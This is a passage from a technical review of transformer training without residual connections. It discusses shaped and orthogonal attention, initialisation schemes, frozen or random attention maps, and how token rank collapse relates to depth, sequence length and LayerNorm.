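Noci, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Shaped Transformer*, cancel the uniform part of attention directly. Shaped attention replaces $A$ with

$$I+A-\frac1T\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top.$$

If attention is nearly uniform, the last two terms almost cancel and the result is close to the identity. In the earlier three-token example, ordinary attention turned the values 8, 4 and 0 into 5, 4 and 3, while shaped attention turns them into 9, 4 and −1. The mean is still 4, but the differences between tokens grow by 25% instead of shrinking by 75%. Some of the weights are negative, so the operation is no longer an average and doesn't have to bring tokens together.

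Noci, Li and colleagues also divide the attention scores by a temperature that grows with the model's width, so that each layer remains close to the identity. They show that token similarity stays well behaved when depth and width grow together. Their model still has residual connections, so the result does not show that they are unnecessary.

*Simplifying Transformer Blocks*, by He and Hofmann, went further and removed the residual connection around attention. It used a trainable version of shaped attention, $aI+bA-cC$, where $A$ is the attention matrix and $C$ is the value of $A$ when all the scores are equal. The coefficients $a$, $b$ and $c$ start at 1, and the query and key weights can start with no effect, so that $A=C$ and attention begins as the identity. He and Hofmann then found that they could also remove the value and output maps. The simplified models had about 15% fewer parameters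 than standard ones and learned as much per training step.

Without value and output maps, the attention branch computes

$$aX+(bA-cC)X,$$

where $X$ is its normalised input. The term $aX$ is a residual connection in all but name. In a further variant, the attention and MLP branches run side by side, and the same term replaces the residual connection around the MLP too. These models are good evidence that a transformer doesn't need value and output maps. They are much weaker evidence that it can do without a direct path from each token to itself.

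### Changing only the initial weights

*Cutting the Skip* (Ji et al., ICLR 2026) aims to improve the conditioning of the Jacobian by changing only the initial weights, leaving the attention formula unchanged.

Ji and colleagues build the value and output maps by factoring a random square matrix as $USV^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $S$ holds the singular values. They discard $S$ and set $W_V=3U$ and $W_O=3V^\top$. All the singular values of $W_VW_O$ are then equal, so the product stretches every direction by the same factor.

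They choose the query and key weights so that

$$W_QW_K^\top=\alpha Z+\beta I,$$

where $Z$ is a random matrix whose entries have variance $1/d$. Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are just two constants, which they set to 2 and 0.6 for their main model, and have nothing to do with the residual strength or the weight scale discussed earlier. Before the usual division, the score between tokens $t$ and $s$ is

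$$\alpha\,X_tZX_s^\top+\beta\,X_t\cdot X_s.$$

The first term is random. The second favours each token's attention to itself, because a token normally overlaps more with itself than with any other token. If all tokens have unit-variance entries and pairwise similarity $\rho$, a token's score with itself exceeds its score with any other token by $\beta d(1-\rho)$ in expectation.

With $d=768$, a single head of full width and division by $\sqrt d$, this advantage is about 16.6 for unrelated tokens. The random variation between scores has a standard deviation of about 2, so each token attends almost entirely to itself. At $\rho=0.9$ the advantage is only 1.7, and other tokens often score higher. The initialisation can therefore help keep distinct tokens distinct, but it can't separate tokens that have already merged. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the identity term in the weights doesn't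 guarantee a dominant diagonal in the scores.

Real heads are also narrower than those in this calculation. In a model with 12 heads of width 64, each head's $W_QW_K^\top$ has rank at most 64, so it can only approximate a 768-dimensional identity matrix. This should weaken each token's preference for attending to itself.

This method seems prone to the problem that made He and colleagues reject identity attention. Ji and colleagues' proof relies on attention responding only weakly to its input, and more weakly as $\beta$ grows, which comes with small query and key gradients. But in practice each token still attends partly to other tokens, and adaptive optimisers enlarge small updates, which may be why training still works.

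Ji and colleagues tested the initialisation on ViT-Base, the 12-layer vision transformer from which they had removed all residual connections. They gave its MLPs orthogonal initial weights as well. The ImageNet accuracies, including those given earlier, were:

| Model | AdamW | SOAP |
|---|---|---|
| With residual connections | 80.3% | 80.1% |
| Without, ordinary initialisation | 61.4% | 77.0% |
| Without, new initialisation | 78.1% | 80.8% |

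With 1,000 classes, chance accuracy is 0.1%, so the unrepaired model trained with AdamW scored about 600 times better than chance. Removing every residual connection from this 12-layer model slowed training and lowered its accuracy by 19 points, but the model could still be trained. The 36-layer language models, by contrast, stopped improving at a loss of about 7.5.

With AdamW, the new initialisation recovered 16.7 of the lost points. Switching the optimiser to SOAP without changing the initialisation recovered 15.6. These gains add up to far more than the original loss, so the two changes probably fix much of the same problem.

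The combination beat the ordinary model by half a point, which is too little to mean much without error bars. Ji and colleagues also switched off drop path, a regularisation method that randomly skips branches during training and only makes sense with residual connections. This made the comparison more even, but it may have lowered the ordinary model's score.

They found larger differences in models trained without labels, using DINO, a method in which a network learns to match the outputs of a slowly changing copy of itself. They froze a smaller 12-layer vision transformer after DINO training and used its features for other tasks:

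- On VOC 2012, an image segmentation benchmark, features from one layer scored 62.3 without residual connections and 56.3 with them.
- On ADE20K, which has more complex scenes, the scores were 22.5 and 23.7, a slight loss for the model without residual connections. Combining features from several layers reversed the order, to 26.3 and 26.0.
- In finding the main object in VOC 2012 images, the model without residual connections scored 53.5 against 32.3. A version with only nine layers still scored 34.8.

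Ji and colleagues explain these gains by arguing that residual connections keep putting shallow features back into deep layers. The experiments don't test this explanation directly, because they changed the initialisation along with the architecture. They do show that a transformer without residual connections can learn useful features and isn't merely a worse version of the standard model.

### Attention that rotates instead of averaging

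*Orthogonal Self-Attention* (2026) replaces softmax altogether. It builds the attention matrix from queries $Q=XW_Q$ and keys $K=XW_K$ as

$$A=\exp\left(\frac{a}{\sqrt{d_v}}\left(QK^\top-KQ^\top\right)\right),$$

where $\exp$ is the matrix exponential, $d_v$ is the width of a head and $a$ is a trainable number. Swapping rows and columns in the bracketed matrix reverses its sign, and the exponential of such a matrix is always orthogonal. With two tokens, the attention matrix is an ordinary rotation,

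$$A=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta&\sin\theta\\-\sin\theta&\cos\theta\end{pmatrix},$$

whose angle $\theta$ depends on the tokens.

If the value-output product is orthogonal too and there are no MLPs, a stack of single-head layers preserves the rank and all the singular values of the token matrix. Tokens that start orthogonal and equal in length stay that way. This is a stronger guarantee than any softmax method offers, but cosine similarities can still change. For example, if two orthogonal tokens have squared lengths of 1.9 and 0.1, mixing them with a 45-degree rotation gives them equal lengths and a cosine similarity of 0.9 in absolute value, without changing the singular values.

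The method starts with a small $a$, so attention is again close to the identity at first. It also needs less compute than softmax on long sequences. The bracketed matrix has rank at most $2d_v$, so the exponential requires only a small matrix calculation, and the total compute grows linearly with the number of tokens instead of quadratically.

The method does not work with a causal mask, so it cannot simply replace attention in a GPT-style model. A causal attention matrix is lower triangular, and a lower triangular matrix can be orthogonal only if it is diagonal with entries of 1 or −1, in which case it does not mix tokens.

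The only experiment is on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. A vision transformer with orthogonal attention and neither residual connections nor LayerNorm matched the standard model on test data and trained nearly as fast. The softmax model also learned the task without residual connections, but it trained more slowly and did worse on test data. MNIST is therefore too easy to show whether orthogonal attention makes a model trainable when it would otherwise fail, and the paper calls the experiment an initial validation.

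### A recipe for 24-layer language models

*The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method from *Cutting the Skip* works poorly in networks deeper than 12 layers. The paper extends the method to 24-layer language models with a causal mask, keeping normalisation but removing all residual connections.

Their recipe initialises the attention and MLP branches with orthogonal weights. Each head's query and key maps start nearly equal, which again favours each token's attention to itself. They also replace AdamW with an optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a whole. Of the three they tried, KL Shampoo reached the lowest loss, SOAP came close, and Muon learned more slowly.

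The last ingredient multiplies the attention scores in layer $\ell$ by $1.1^{-\ell}$, so the scores in layer 24 are about a tenth of their usual size. This lowered the training loss further. Ji and colleagues say it keeps attention from becoming too concentrated, but smaller scores also make attention more uniform, which should make token representations more similar. The lower loss suggests that keeping tokens as distinct as possible in every layer is not always best for training.

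They trained models with 194 million parameters on about 13 billion tokens of educational web text. After the same number of steps, the model without residual connections averaged 0.435 accuracy on eight question-answering and common-sense benchmarks. The models with residual connections averaged 0.452 when trained with KL Shampoo and 0.449 with AdamW. Random guessing would give about 0.35, so the margin over guessing without residual connections was about five sixths of the margin for the KL Shampoo model with them.

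Changing parts of the recipe had a much larger effect:

| Model without residual connections | Training loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary initialisation, KL Shampoo | stalled near 7.38 |
| Orthogonal initialisation, AdamW | 6.48 after 20,000 steps |
| Full recipe | about 2.67 |

Ji and colleagues also replaced the layer-dependent scaling with normalised queries and keys, and the loss in that run stalled near 7.4. Guessing uniformly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.4, so the stalled runs had improved by about 3 and may have learned little more than token frequencies, like the 36-layer models of 2023.

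The test of ordinary initialisation is not quite conclusive, because its highest learning rate was $3\times10^{-4}$, while the full recipe used $5\times10^{-4}$. Ji and colleagues also report that the plateau appeared within the first 1,000 steps, while the learning rate was still rising from zero. The plateau probably reflects a real failure, but a wider search would strengthen the case.

KL Shampoo, the better optimiser, is also slower. The model without residual connections completed 1.70 training steps per second with KL Shampoo, while a standard model with AdamW completed 4.77. Both models trained for the same number of steps, so the one without residual connections took nearly three times as long. Muon ran at 4.60 steps per second but reached a higher loss than KL Shampoo.

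The study mainly concerns quantisation, which means storing numbers with fewer bits. A few very large activations make this difficult because the available values must then cover a wider range. The residual path carries large activations from layer to layer, whereas layers without it keep mixing them with other coordinates. With 8-bit weights and 6-bit activations, the model without residual connections still averaged 0.414, while the standard model trained with KL Shampoo fell to 0.348, which is no better than guessing.

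### How far the vision and language results reach

For vision, the strongest evidence is the 12-layer ViT-Base, which matched its standard counterpart on ImageNet without any change to the attention formula. For language, He and colleagues trained models of up to 108 layers with altered attention and Adam, but the models learned slowly. Ji and colleagues kept softmax attention and came close to a standard model at 24 layers, but they needed a more computationally demanding optimiser. They also report stable training for a model with 730 million parameters, which was wider but no deeper. They list greater depth as an open problem.

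The language models here were at least twice as deep as the vision models and used a causal mask. They also had to predict a different token at each position, while an image classifier can partly succeed using an average over patches. These differences make it hard to conclude that language models depend more on residual connections than vision models do. Training a 12-layer language model and a 36-layer vision transformer with the same recipe would help separate the effect of depth from that of the task.

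## What happens when the query-key maps are frozen, random or uniform?

Freezing the query-key map does not always freeze attention. The scores depend on the token vectors as well as on $W_Q$ and $W_K$, so attention can still change during training if something else changes the vectors. Four modifications that all look like "random" or "frozen" attention differ in this respect:

| Modified model | Can attention respond to the input? | What trains |
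|---|---|---|
| Frozen query and key weights | Yes | Everything else |
| Fixed random mixing matrix | No | Everything else |
| Exactly uniform attention | No | Everything else |
| Fully random transformer | Yes | Only the input and output embeddings |

All four normally keep their residual connections.

### Frozen query and key weights

In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, a 2025 paper that shares its first author with the 2021 collapse theorem, Dong and colleagues compared an ordinary Llama-style language model with two modified versions. In Frozen-QK, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ keep their random initial values. In MixiT, a fixed random matrix replaces attention altogether. They searched for good hyperparameters on each task:

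| Task | Standard | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 100% | 97.01% | 11.24% |
| k-hop | 99.99% | 96.73% | 48.58% |
| Decimal addition | 98.58% | 100% | 100% |
| Modular addition | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Balanced parentheses | 95.80% | 97.38% | 96.17% |
| Yelp review sentiment | 90.55% | 90.86% | 92.56% |
| Wikitext-103, log perplexity | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| FineWeb-Edu, log perplexity | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |

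Log perplexity is the average loss per token, so lower is better. In the k-hop task, the model finds the previous occurrence of the current token, moves to the token after it, and repeats this up to 16 times. For example, two hops from the final "a" in "adcada" lead to "d" and then "c".

Frozen-QK came close to the standard model on every task, including retrieval. Transformers usually use an induction head, a two-layer circuit, to find the value that belongs to a key. In the first layer, each value attends to the key before it and copies that key's vector. In the second, the query attends to the value whose copied key matches it.

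A little algebra shows why random query and key weights needn't prevent this. Let $W_Q$ and $W_K$ be the frozen weights in the second layer, and let $B=W_VW_O$ be the trainable map with which the first layer copies a key's vector $x_b$. Training can choose $B$ so that

$$BW_K=W_Q.$$

This equation has a solution whenever the columns of $W_K$ are linearly independent, which is almost certain for random weights. Leaving aside normalisation and whatever else the position holds, the score between a query $x_a$ and the copy of $x_b$ is then

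$$\frac{(x_aW_Q)\cdot(x_bBW_K)}{\sqrt{d_k}}=\frac{(x_aW_Q)\cdot(x_bW_Q)}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

With heads of width 256 and standard weights, the attention score is about 16 when the two tokens match and typically within 1 or 2 of zero when they don't, so nearly all the attention goes to the matching token. The value map has learned to translate tokens into a form that the frozen weights can match.

If $2d_k\le d$, a single head with random query and key weights can produce any combination of query and key, because some token vector maps to both. But all heads in a layer receive the same vector. In a typical model the head widths add up to $d$, so that vector can produce any desired queries and keys in only about half of the heads at once.

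*Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) makes a related choice when freezing attention weights, though at pretrained values. It leaves the query and key normalisation gains trainable so that the scale of the scores can adapt to longer contexts.

Dong and colleagues also state a theorem that a single layer with frozen query and key weights, enough heads and an MLP can approximate any continuous causal function on a bounded set of inputs. This can't be right as written. If all the tokens in a sequence are the same, every weighted average of their values is the same, so the layer gives the same output at every position, while a causal function may give different outputs. Rotary position embeddings, which Llama-style models use, don't help, because they rotate the queries and keys but not the values. Adding a position vector to each token removes this counterexample.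 The induction-head result is better evidence of what Frozen-QK can do, because it comes from a model of ordinary size that learned the task.

At initialisation, Frozen-QK is identical to an ordinary transformer, so its tokens are just as likely to collapse. Freezing the query and key weights doesn't protect it, because attention over identical tokens gives the same output whatever the attention weights are. The language models in this comparison had 8 or 12 layers and residual connections, and their tokens evidently didn't collapse badly enough to prevent learning.

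### A fixed random mixing matrix

MixiT replaces the attention matrix with

$$A=I+M-\bar M,$$

where $M$ is a random matrix that stays fixed, and $\bar M$ replaces each of its entries with the average of that row. Each row of $A$ therefore sums to one, but some weights are negative. This is shaped attention with random numbers in place of the softmax weights. Every input gets the same mixing pattern, while the value maps, the MLPs and the embeddings train as usual.

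Dong and colleagues prove that this design is stable at initialisation. Their theorem applies to a stack of MixiT attention layers without MLPs, as the width and the number of layers grow together in a fixed ratio. The overlaps between tokens then follow a stochastic differential equation, so they drift and fluctuate gradually with depth instead of converging to the same value within a few layers. The drift term lengthens the token vectors but doesn't systematically raise the overlap between different tokens. The theorem doesn't cover depth that grows faster than width, and it covers only the forward pass, although Dong and colleagues also say that it rules out vanishing gradients.

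The paper leaves unclear how much the tokens mix at the start, because it gives two different scales for the random matrix. In the proof, the entries have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{dT}$. For orthogonal tokens of equal length, the squared length of the mixing term is then only $1/d$ that of the identity term, or 0.2% at a width of 512. The formula in the main text, read literally, gives the entries a *variance* of $1/\sqrt{dT}$, which raises that ratio to 71% at the same width for sequences of 256 tokens. If the experiments followed the proof, MixiT's tokens stay distinct largely because they hardly interact at first.

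MixiT's results make sense given where each task's relevant information is. In ten-digit addition, the two digits to add are always the same distance apart, so a fixed attention pattern can combine them. The sentiment of a review depends largely on which words it contains. In retrieval, the position of the answer changes with every input, and MixiT did no better than picking at random among the values shown. The earlier baseline of about 13% for such guesses is the average of $1/m$ over sequences of $m=1$ to 30 pairs.

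The 48.58% on k-hop is harder to interpret. The chance level depends on the alphabet size and how often the answer is undefined, and Dong and colleagues report neither. Their test set also has only 100 sequences.

They conclude that MixiT cannot form induction heads, and argue that it can't be a universal approximator because its mixing is linear in the input. But its MLPs are nonlinear, and they could make retrieval possible. A retrieval sequence has at most 61 tokens from a vocabulary of 256, so 8 bits are enough to identify each token. An early MLP could write each token's bits into coordinates reserved for its position, using 488 of the 1,024 coordinates in the wider models. The next mixing step would bring all the bits to the last position, where later MLPs could compare the query with each key. Two layers are probably too few for this, but the hyperparameter search went up to eight.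 MixiT may therefore fail partly because it is hard to train, even though its tokens start out distinct.

Dong and colleagues suggest that MixiT could be used to test whether a task needs attention that responds to the input, but the result can depend on the number of heads, each of which has its own random matrix. On decimal addition, a MixiT model with 16 heads and width 512 scored 34.7%, while the best setting found had 64 heads and scored 100%. Someone who tried only the 16-head model would have wrongly concluded that addition needs input-dependent attention.

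In a separate test, small two-layer models memorised 262,144 random associations:

| Model | Accuracy | Trainable weights | Bits stored per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 790,400 | 2.98 |
| Frozen-QK | 69% | 724,352 | 2.25 |
| MixiT | 67% | 724,736 | 2.18 |
| Frozen MLPs | 19% | 394,880 | 1.13 |

The paper's text swaps the values for Frozen-QK and frozen MLPs, but the arithmetic agrees with this table. Freezing the query and key weights reduced the number of trainable weights by 8% and accuracy by 31 points. The standard model memorised everything, so its capacity may be higher than measured. Since Frozen-QK and MixiT did about equally well, attention that responds to the input seems to add little here unless its query and key weights can be trained.

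### Exactly uniform attention

If all queries or all keys are zero, every score is zero and each token attends equally to everything it can see. Whether this lasts depends on which weights are zero. With $G$ for the derivative of the loss with respect to the scores,

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial W_Q}=\frac{X^\top G\,XW_K}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial W_K}=\frac{X^\top G^\top XW_Q}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

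If only $W_Q$ is zero, as at the start of E-SPA training, attention can become selective after the first step. If $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are both zero, their gradients are also zero, so no ordinary optimiser will ever change them and attention stays frozen even if the researcher meant to train it.

Small random weights don't have this problem. Giorlandino and Goldt trained a transformer with a single attention layer to predict masked words in TinyStories, using different initial weight scales. With small weights, attention began almost uniform and became more varied as the model learned. With large weights, the entropy of attention fell to nearly zero and the model trained poorly.

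Even with a residual connection, uniform attention makes tokens more alike at every layer, as calculated earlier. Training can counteract this by reducing the value weights, even if attention never changes.

A model with permanently uniform attention can still learn a good deal. Modular addition is easy in principle, because the sum of two numbers doesn't depend on their order and an MLP can compute it from the average of their embeddings. Checking whether parentheses are balanced takes only two layers. If opening brackets are embedded as 1 and closing brackets as −1, the average over the sequence so far is negative wherever closing brackets outnumber opening ones, and an MLP can flag those positions. A second averaging layer then detects whether any position was flagged and whether the total is zero.

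In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) replaced attention in a two-layer model of width 512 with a plain sum over the current and all earlier tokens, which is close to uniform attention. The model scored 97.32% on parenthesis balancing, but only 26.39% on decimal addition and 17.67% on retrieval.

### Training only the embeddings

Zhong and Andreas mainly study transformers whose layers all stay frozen at their random initial values. They train only the token and position embeddings and the unembedding (the output map). For addition, a two-layer model of width 1,024 has about 104,000 trainable weights and 25 million frozen ones. It nonetheless reached a median accuracy of 100% over ten random initialisations on modular addition, decimal addition, retrieval and balanced parentheses. An LSTM with all its weights trained reached 53% on decimal addition.

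The table compares this model with more restricted ones:

| Model | Retrieval | Decimal addition | Parentheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, width 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, training only the unembedding | 17.7% | 27.3% | 92.3% |
| Plain sum instead of attention, width 512 | 17.67% | 26.39% | 97.32% |
| Random, width 16 | 7.5% | 26.6% | 87.3% |

The model with fixed input embeddings did about as well on retrieval and addition as the one with no selective attention. This is expected, because the initial weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, which at width 1,024 gives the scores a standard deviation of about 0.4. Most attention weights are therefore within a factor of 1.5 of uniform. Training the embeddings can align tokens with the directions that the frozen weights amplify most, which can raise scores into the tens and make attention selective. Zhong and Andreas found attention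 patterns in the trained models that match the two steps of an induction head.

At width 16, the same initialisation makes selective attention impossible. LayerNorm fixes the length of the vectors, so no embeddings can raise an attention score much above 0.1. The scale of the initial weights is part of a frozen model's architecture, and here it limits the model's capacity.

The repeated scores of around 27% on decimal addition are close to the floor for this task if accuracy counts each output token separately, which seems likely. A model could then score about 20% without adding anything, by guessing the first ten digits, usually predicting correctly whether an eleventh follows, and putting the end marker in the right place.

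Random transformers were much weaker at memorisation and language. They memorised 4.5% of a set of random associations, compared with 80.5% for a fully trained model of the same size. On TinyStories, a random model of width 512 with about 10 million trainable weights reached a loss of 2.64. A fully trained model of width 32 did about as well with 0.7 million weights, and the best fully trained models reached 1.35.

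Zhong and Andreas explain this by "subspace selection", in which the embeddings steer the activations into a few directions where the random layers already compute something useful. On this account, a random transformer can learn only tasks that fit into few dimensions. They supported this by having random transformers imitate other random networks, and the error rose sharply once the imitated network was more than about 12 to 16 dimensions wide.

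### Does collapse explain why deeper random models fail?

Adding layers made the random transformer worse. Zhong and Andreas found that two layers reached a lower loss on TinyStories than four. Dong and colleagues found a much larger effect on decimal addition:

| Model | 2 layers | 8 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random transformer | 100% | 23.53% | 22.88% |
| MixiT | 100% | 100% | 100% |

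The deeper random transformers performed near the minimum score. The paper attributes their failure to rank collapse and MixiT's success to mixing that keeps tokens distinct.

That may be right, but MixiT also trains its MLPs and value maps, which the random transformer does not. A fully trainable 16-layer model that needs only two layers can learn to make the other 14 do nothing. In the random transformer, every extra layer adds another random function of the tokens that training can't remove. This would make deep models harder to control even if their tokens stayed distinct. Frozen-QK combines ordinary softmax attention and random query-key maps with trainable MLPs and value maps, and it performed well with 8 or 12 layers in language modelling. This suggests that random query-key maps alone aren't enough to cause the failure.

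The random transformer also has a way to resist collapse. In a pre-norm model, the size of a branch's output doesn't depend on the length of its input, so the model can strengthen the residual path relative to the frozen branches by learning longer embeddings. If the model failed because of collapse, it must either not have learned longer embeddings or not have benefited from them because weaker branches compute less.

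Dong and colleagues measured the covariance between the last-layer vectors of different tokens as direct evidence of collapse. In random transformers, it rose from 0.002 at 2 layers to 0.021 at 8, fell slightly to 0.019 at 16, and reached 0.054 at 32. In MixiT, it stayed between 0.001 and 0.003. These measurements come from language models on Wikitext, not from the addition models that failed. Covariance depends on the size of the activations. If each coordinate has a variance of about 1, a covariance of 0.054 means a token similarity of about 0.05, which is far from collapse, but the same covariance could come from nearly identical tokens if the activations are much smaller.

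They also suggest that rank collapse explains subspace selection, but the measurements of Zhong and Andreas don't fit this very well. If the layers were squeezing tokens together, the ten most important directions should hold a larger share of the variance with depth. In the random models for modular addition, that share fell from 72.9% in the embeddings to 63.6% after the first layer and 44.7% after the second. In a four-layer language model, it was 43% in the embeddings and between 30% and 32% in every later layer. This isn't conclusive, because such an analysis normally subtracts the mean and would miss a vector that all tokens share. Still, the concentration is strongest before the first layer, which suggests that the trained embeddings are its source.

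*Borrowed Geometry* (2026) has the same ambiguity. It compared a frozen, random six-layer transformer of width 5,376 with six frozen layers from Gemma 4 31B, a pretrained Google model. On one binary prediction task, the random model's training loss stayed at 0.693, the loss from guessing each bit, for 50,000 steps. The random model only partly learned copying and addition, and the pretrained layers did better on all three tasks. The architecture alone was evidently not enough, but either collapsed tokens or a lack of useful random circuits would produce this result.

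The cleanest test would keep everything in the random transformer frozen and change only its attention, for example by subtracting the uniform part. If the 8- and 16-layer models then learned to add, collapse would be the likely cause of their earlier failure.

### Why random attention loses rank in long sequences

Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, showed that sequence length matters as well as depth. Suppose that $T$ tokens are orthogonal and have equal lengths, so that the scores are independent. Each attention weight is then $1/T$ plus a random deviation, and the matrix splits into two parts:

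$$A=\frac1T\mathbf1\mathbf1^\top+A^\perp.$$

The uniform part has a singular value of 1, however long the sequence. The entries of $A^\perp$ have a standard deviation of $\sigma/T$, where $\sigma$ depends on the scale of the query and key weights. A random $T\times T$ matrix with such entries has a largest singular value of about

$$\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt T}.$$

If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, $\sigma$ is about 1.3. The second singular value of $A$ is then 0.23 for 128 tokens and 0.06 for 2,048, so the uniform part dominates more as the sequence gets longer.

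They call this "rank collapse in width", where width means the length of the sequence. They measure it with the stable rank, the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It equals 1 for a matrix of rank one. For a single attention layer with output $X$ and no residual connection, they prove that the stable rank of $XX^\top$ tends to 1 as the sequence length $T$ grows. They give the rate as $T^{-3}$, but this seems too fast, because $XX^\top$ has roughly $T$ small eigenvalues, each about $1/T$ of the largest, and the sum of their squares is of order $1/T$ relative to the square of the largest.

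A stable rank near 1 doesn't mean that the tokens have merged. In this setting, two output tokens have an average cosine similarity of

$$\rho=\frac1{1+\sigma^2},$$

which is 0.37 in the example, whether the sequence has a hundred tokens or a million. The stable rank falls because even a modest shared component adds up over many tokens, while their differences are spread over many directions. The tokens do merge in the next layer, if there is still no residual connection and normalisation keeps their lengths fixed. Their similarity then reaches about 0.99 for 128 tokens and more than 0.999 for 2,048. Cirrincione classes collapse with sequence length and collapse with depth as separate phenomena, but in attention without residual connections the first clearly speeds up the second.

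Nait Saada and colleagues also report that the stable rank fell towards 1 when they added residual connections, LayerNorm or both. Their theory uses value weights of variance 1 instead of $1/d$, which makes the attention branch about $\sqrt d$ times larger than its input. If the experiments did the same, a residual connection of strength 1 would act like one of strength 1/28 at width 768. They also saw the effect in untrained BERT-family models, which have ordinary weights. But BERT adds the same segment vector to every token of a sentence, which by itself gives the tokens a similarity of about a third before the first layer. This similarity is enough to bring the stable rank of a long sequence close to 1.

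### Subtracting the uniform part

The proposed fix is to replace $A$ with $A^\perp$. Nait Saada and colleagues prove that the stable rank then grows in proportion to the sequence length instead of falling to 1, and that the value gradients grow much more slowly. The correction adds almost no computation.

The subtraction has limits, which they acknowledge. If the query and key weights are very small, attention is almost exactly uniform, so nothing remains after the subtraction and no signal would get through without a residual connection. The subtraction also slows collapse with depth but doesn't stop it. When they replaced attention with the identity matrix, which doesn't mix tokens, the rank still fell with depth because the layers kept multiplying the tokens by random value matrices. Orthogonal value matrices slowed this fall. In deeper layers, the attention matrix developed more large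 singular values, but removing those as well helped little. They ran no training experiments.

The subtraction doesn't directly repair the query and key gradients either. It removes a constant from the attention matrix, so its derivative with respect to the scores stays the same. Any benefit to these gradients must come from later layers receiving more distinct tokens.

Giorlandino and Goldt studied the same change under the name gain-controlled attention. They subtract the mean value vector from each output of the attention branch, which is equivalent to replacing $A$ with $A^\perp$. Their equations show why this helps when there is a residual connection. As calculated earlier, near-uniform attention normally multiplies $\rho/(1-\rho)$ by $1+\sigma_v^2/\alpha^2$ in each layer. After the mean is gone, the branch adds almost nothing that the tokens share, and the factor becomes approximately

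$$\frac{1}{1+\sigma_v^2Y^{(2)}/\alpha^2},$$

where $Y^{(2)}$ is the sum of the squared attention weights in a row. This is never above 1, so attention no longer pushes tokens together. MLPs still can, and for unlimited depth Giorlandino and Goldt recommend initialising them at the boundary between the ordered and chaotic phases. In a causal model, the mean has to come from the current and earlier tokens only, since otherwise it would reveal the future.

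With this change, a 30-layer BERT-style model trained on TinyStories in settings where the same model with ordinary attention failed to train. Only the attention formula differed, so this result is more direct evidence that the uniform part causes the failure than the comparison between MixiT and the random transformer.

Giorlandino and Goldt describe the experiment as preliminary, and it does not rule out that the model became trainable because the attention branch's output was small. When attention is nearly uniform, subtracting the mean leaves an output close to zero. Multiplying ordinary attention by a small number would also keep the tokens distinct at first, and might have made the model just as trainable.

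## What does changing or removing normalisation do?

LayerNorm has almost no direct effect on how similar tokens are. Dividing a token's vector by its length leaves its direction unchanged, and subtracting the mean of its entries removes only one of its $d$ dimensions. But normalisation sets the length of the vectors when the next layer averages them, computes attention scores from them or adds a branch's output to them, so moving or replacing it can determine whether a model trains.

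### The argument that LayerNorm makes no difference

Dong and colleagues argued that LayerNorm "plays no role" in rank collapse. They wrote it as

$$\mathrm{LN}(X)=(X-\mathbf 1m^\top)S^{-1},$$

where $m$ holds the mean of each column of $X$ and the diagonal matrix $S$ holds the columns' standard deviations. Multiplying by $S^{-1}$ from the right amounts to changing the value weights of the preceding attention layer, and right multiplication cannot raise a matrix's rank.

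Wu and colleagues pointed out that the diagonal matrix is on the wrong side. Each row of $X$ is a token, and LayerNorm rescales each token separately, so the matrix belongs on the left and cannot merge with the value weights.

The formula with column statistics would be an effective remedy for collapse, since it subtracts the mean token and restores the spread of each coordinate. In the earlier three-token example, attention turned the values 8, 4 and 0 into 5, 4 and 3. Normalising the column turns either set into 1.22, 0 and −1.22, which undoes the averaging. The rank does not rise, but the tokens are as distinct as they were before attention. The argument therefore fails even for the operation it describes, because a limit on rank is a poor measure of how close the tokens are to one another.

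### When attention with LayerNorm collapses

Wu and colleagues analysed single-head attention followed by LayerNorm, without residual connections or MLPs. They treated LayerNorm as rescaling only. Suppose that the query and key weights are bounded, every value map is orthogonal, the starting tokens are linearly independent, and every token can influence every other, directly or through intermediate tokens. The distance between tokens after $\ell$ layers is then at most a constant times

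$$\left(1-T\epsilon^{2r}\right)^{\ell/(2r)},$$

where $\epsilon$ is again the smallest attention weight the mask allows and $r$ is the number of steps that influence needs to spread. An orthogonal map only rotates the tokens together, so it cannot undo the averaging, and restoring their lengths doesn't undo it either.

The bound is loose. For uniform attention over 128 tokens, it takes about 177 layers to halve, although uniform attention makes the tokens identical after one layer. The theorem also excludes causal masks, because later tokens cannot influence the first one. For causal masks, Wu and colleagues assume that every pair of starting tokens has non-negative similarity. Random embeddings don't meet this condition, because about half of their pairs have slightly negative similarity.

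Other value maps can prevent collapse. Wu and colleagues give an example with two tokens in the plane, a causal mask, and query and key weights of zero. The first token attends to itself and the second attends equally to both. Take the value map

$$W_V=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and start the tokens at $(0,1)$ and $(-0.5,-0.87)$. The first token never moves. For the second, averaging gives $(-0.25,0.07)$, which the value map turns into $(-0.25,-0.43)$. That is the second token's old vector at half the length. LayerNorm doubles it again, so both tokens stay put at any depth, with a cosine similarity of −0.87.

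Without LayerNorm, the second token enters the next layer at half its length, and the pull of the first token outweighs it. After ten layers the two tokens are about 0.01 apart. In this example, with the first token at $(0,1)$, about 40% of starting directions for the second token lead to the arrangement that LayerNorm preserves.

Wu and colleagues extended this to causal attention with any number of tokens. They proved that some weights keep the tokens from approaching a single direction for a set of inputs with positive measure. But they chose those weights to prevent collapse, and their convergence argument assumes that all earlier tokens have already settled. In their simulations, only a small range of inputs led to tokens that didn't share a single direction. The result concerns what a network with LayerNorm can represent, so it doesn't show that random initial weights avoid collapse.

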